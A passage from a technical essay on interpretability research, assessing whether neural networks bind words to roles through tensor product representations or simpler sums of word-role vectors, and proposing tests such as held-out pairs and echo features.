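Much of this agreement follows from the design. The real hidden state already contains the verb, the object, the token's position and everything else the encoder fails to capture, so the encoder has to supply only the change of subject. An encoder that explained little of the variance in whole hidden states could still produce a nearly perfect patch.

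The task is even easier at the subject's token. Later words can't affect the hidden state at *linguist*, so it is the same in every sentence with that subject. A table with one vector for each of the 77 subjects would predict the change exactly, and an encoder with 128 numbers per filler has room for such a table. In early layers, patches have the most effect at this token.

In late layers, the place where patching has an effect shifts to the final token, whose hidden state can depend on the whole prompt. Agreement between the two patches is more informative there, because the effect of changing the subject could have varied with the verb and object. But the correlation also includes the many places where neither patch has much effect. Zhang and McCoy give no baseline to show how easily the correlation could reach 0.999.

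A suitable baseline would be an ordinary steering vector, the difference between the average hidden state for sentences about linguists and the average for sentences about actors. When every subject occurs equally often with every verb and object, the best atomic fit gives exactly this difference, because the contributions of verbs and objects cancel. The constructed patches would probably match it closely. If so, the experiment mainly confirms that adding an average difference has the same effect as copying a real hidden state.

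### What a good fit leaves open

None of the four derivations depends on the tensor product, since W(f ⊗ r) can be replaced in each by an arbitrary vector for the pair. The terms in the analogy still cancel, the patch still changes one term, and probes and autoencoder features still work if the pair vectors are independent enough. Zhang and McCoy propose that when successful explanations share a structural assumption, each success supports that assumption. By that reasoning, each success here supports the assumption that pair vectors add, which all four derivations share.

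McCoy and colleagues argue that a good fit is meaningful because tensor products can represent so few functions. With positions counted from the left, for example, any such code must satisfy

code(QMZ) − code(QS) + code(VS) = code(VMZ)

A network could easily have violated this constraint, but a sum of atomic pair vectors satisfies it too. On the left-hand side, Q in first position and S in second position each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave V, M and Z in their positions. A good fit is therefore evidence for a sum over pairs and for the chosen roles, but it does not establish that the pair vectors are composed of parts.

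The imitation is exact when the encoder has enough dimensions. If the filler vectors are linearly independent and so are the role vectors, then the products f ⊗ r are also linearly independent. So for any choice of target vectors, one per product, some matrix W maps each product to its target. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder can reach such degenerate solutions.

Zhang and McCoy's sentence encoders have room for independent fillers, since they use 82 fillers with at least 128 numbers each. They chose four numbers per role so that the three roles could also be independent, which dual vectors require. Unbinding does not require independent fillers, so an encoder with short filler vectors could still unbind exactly while forcing words to share dimensions. The 2018 fits to sequence-reversing networks, which reached 82% with three numbers per digit, come closer to testing this.

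The constructed probes have the same problem. Zhang and McCoy take the success of these probes as a sign that the probes for different roles use shared filler representations, since all of them use the same matrix F. But when F has a separate dimension for every word, the rest of the formula can adapt F to each role independently, so any set of probes can be written this way, just as the full-size tensor product probe could reproduce any linear probes for Othello-GPT.

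### Tests that separate the accounts

The held-out pair test can distinguish the accounts, because with an atomic code the encoder has no basis for predicting a missing pair. Zhang and McCoy ran a small version on their recurrent networks, leaving out one symbol at each of the six positions. Substitution accuracy averaged 94% on sequences with at least one missing pair. It was 100% for the networks without gates, about 95% to 96% for LSTMs, and 82% and 91% for the two GRUs.

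McCoy and colleagues' strict baseline assumes that the decoder knows the missing items and lacks only their order, so a single missing pair cannot count as evidence. If Zhang and McCoy drew the test sequences at random, about 88% of them contained only one. But this baseline strongly favors the atomic code. If the encoder had learned nothing about 2 in first place, the decoder would more plausibly have to guess among 20 symbols. The results are hard to explain unless the pairs share structure.

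Their test for sentences is weaker. They left seven nouns out of the subject role and seven others out of the object role, and R² for the three embedding models fell only from 0.973 to 0.951. But R² can stay high even if the encoder gets the roles wrong. Suppose *subject* is (1, 0.1) and *object* is (1, −0.1). The first column of the table is then the sum of the two nouns, and the second is a tenth of their difference. If the nouns vary independently, the first column holds 99% of the variance, although it is the same whichever noun is the subject. An encoder could predict that column for a missing noun-role pair from the noun alone. A better test would check whether the predicted vector distinguishes *the coach will see the nurse* from *the nurse will see the coach*.

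Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a test that needs no tensor product encoder. If a network uses one matrix to put words into a position, its feature dictionary should contain several vectors for the same word that differ only in where the word occurs, which they call *echo features*. One linear map should then turn many of these vectors into their counterparts. Finding such a map for many features would be strong evidence that the network applies the same rule to different words.

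The number of examples has to be large relative to the dimensions of the space. There is always a matrix that maps any 77 linearly independent vectors to any 77 others, so a perfect match for 77 occupations in a hidden state of several thousand numbers would not be evidence of a rule. A researcher could fit the map on 60 occupations and test it on the other 17. This test can succeed only if the words share dimensions. If every word has its own dimension, a map fitted to some words cannot predict a new one, even when the code follows a rule.

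Compressed fits are another option if they include a control on an atomic code, like the random coding in the Othello-GPT study.

### Positions on the linear representation hypothesis

Both McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy cite *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, 2023) for a formal statement of the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues credit the hypothesis with unifying analogies, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, three of the four methods that Zhang and McCoy derive. McCoy and colleagues present the sum of concept vectors as only one framing of the hypothesis. An argument against summing *word* vectors therefore does not refute the broader claim that networks represent concepts as directions, because that claim does not specify what counts as a concept.

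*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, challenges a different part of the hypothesis. A time on a clock face, for example, needs two coordinates, because no single direction can keep the hours in order and also put 12 next to both 11 and 1. Features like this rule out one direction per concept, but they are compatible with a sum in which each feature has its own subspace. Zhang and McCoy say that tensor products accommodate them, because a filler vector can have many dimensions. If fillers are bound to roles by multiplication, the same shape should also reappear, linearly transformed, in every role the filler can occupy. Engels and colleagues describe linear transformations that place such shapes in the same space. In a footnote, Wattenberg and Viégas link this work to binding and read it as a sign that networks may be able to learn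 something like the position-matrix scheme.

In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas accepted the evidence for feature vectors but called for research on how networks relate them. They worried that methods that assume a bag of features would give misleading results on a compositional code. If a network encodes an ordered pair as x + Ay, a dictionary for m concepts will contain 2m features. If it binds the pair with a compressed outer product, there can be m² features, most of them too rare for a dictionary to find. They called these hidden features "dark matter" and gave the example of *inspiring architecture*, a combination that might be too rare to find even if both of its parts are common.

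An early sparse autoencoder had already produced features that looked like combinations. It had one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions. Wattenberg and Viégas hoped that someone would find a principled way to factor such features. The tensor product encoders and the probe for Othello-GPT do this when the experimenter knows the factors in advance, but they do not yet factor a dictionary of unlabelled features.

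Zhang and McCoy hold that tensor products contain the linear representation hypothesis and are more expressive. This is true if a linear representation means a sum of word vectors, because a tensor product code reduces to that sum when every word has the same role. But the tensor product is the narrower hypothesis if a linear representation means a sum of vectors for word-role pairs. Every tensor product code is such a sum, but few sets of pair vectors can be built from a small number of factors. This restriction makes the tensor product useful, because only the narrower hypothesis predicts the vector for a pair that the encoder has not seen.

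The opposite position is that conjunctive features, with one vector for each combination, are enough. McCoy and colleagues reject this option in a footnote, mainly because a language model would have to learn so many vectors. But a hidden state can probably represent that many, and features such as *prepositions in poetry* are what a conjunctive code would produce. CLIP's vectors for whole objects also look close to atomic.

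A theoretical result gives this view some further support. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that predicts which words can come next in sentences with nested phrases. It stores the symbols of the grammar as vectors in low-dimensional subspaces, using perpendicular directions for simplicity. So a transformer can handle hierarchy without similar symbols having similar vectors. The paper presents the construction as support for the linear representation hypothesis. The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of nesting, and the number of neurons grows with the square of the number of grammar rules. But the construction uses hand-chosen weights, and a trained network may do something else. The same vectors would also count as a tensor product representation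 with a separate slot for each symbol and level.

The held-out pair tests are better evidence against a purely conjunctive code than the size of the vocabulary. Where they succeed, as with full stops in seven language models, the pair vectors must share some structure. That structure need not always be a product, since addition can be enough when a hidden state holds only one pair. Nobody has yet shown which of the thousands of features that autoencoders find in ordinary text are conjunctions with shared parts and which are separate concepts.
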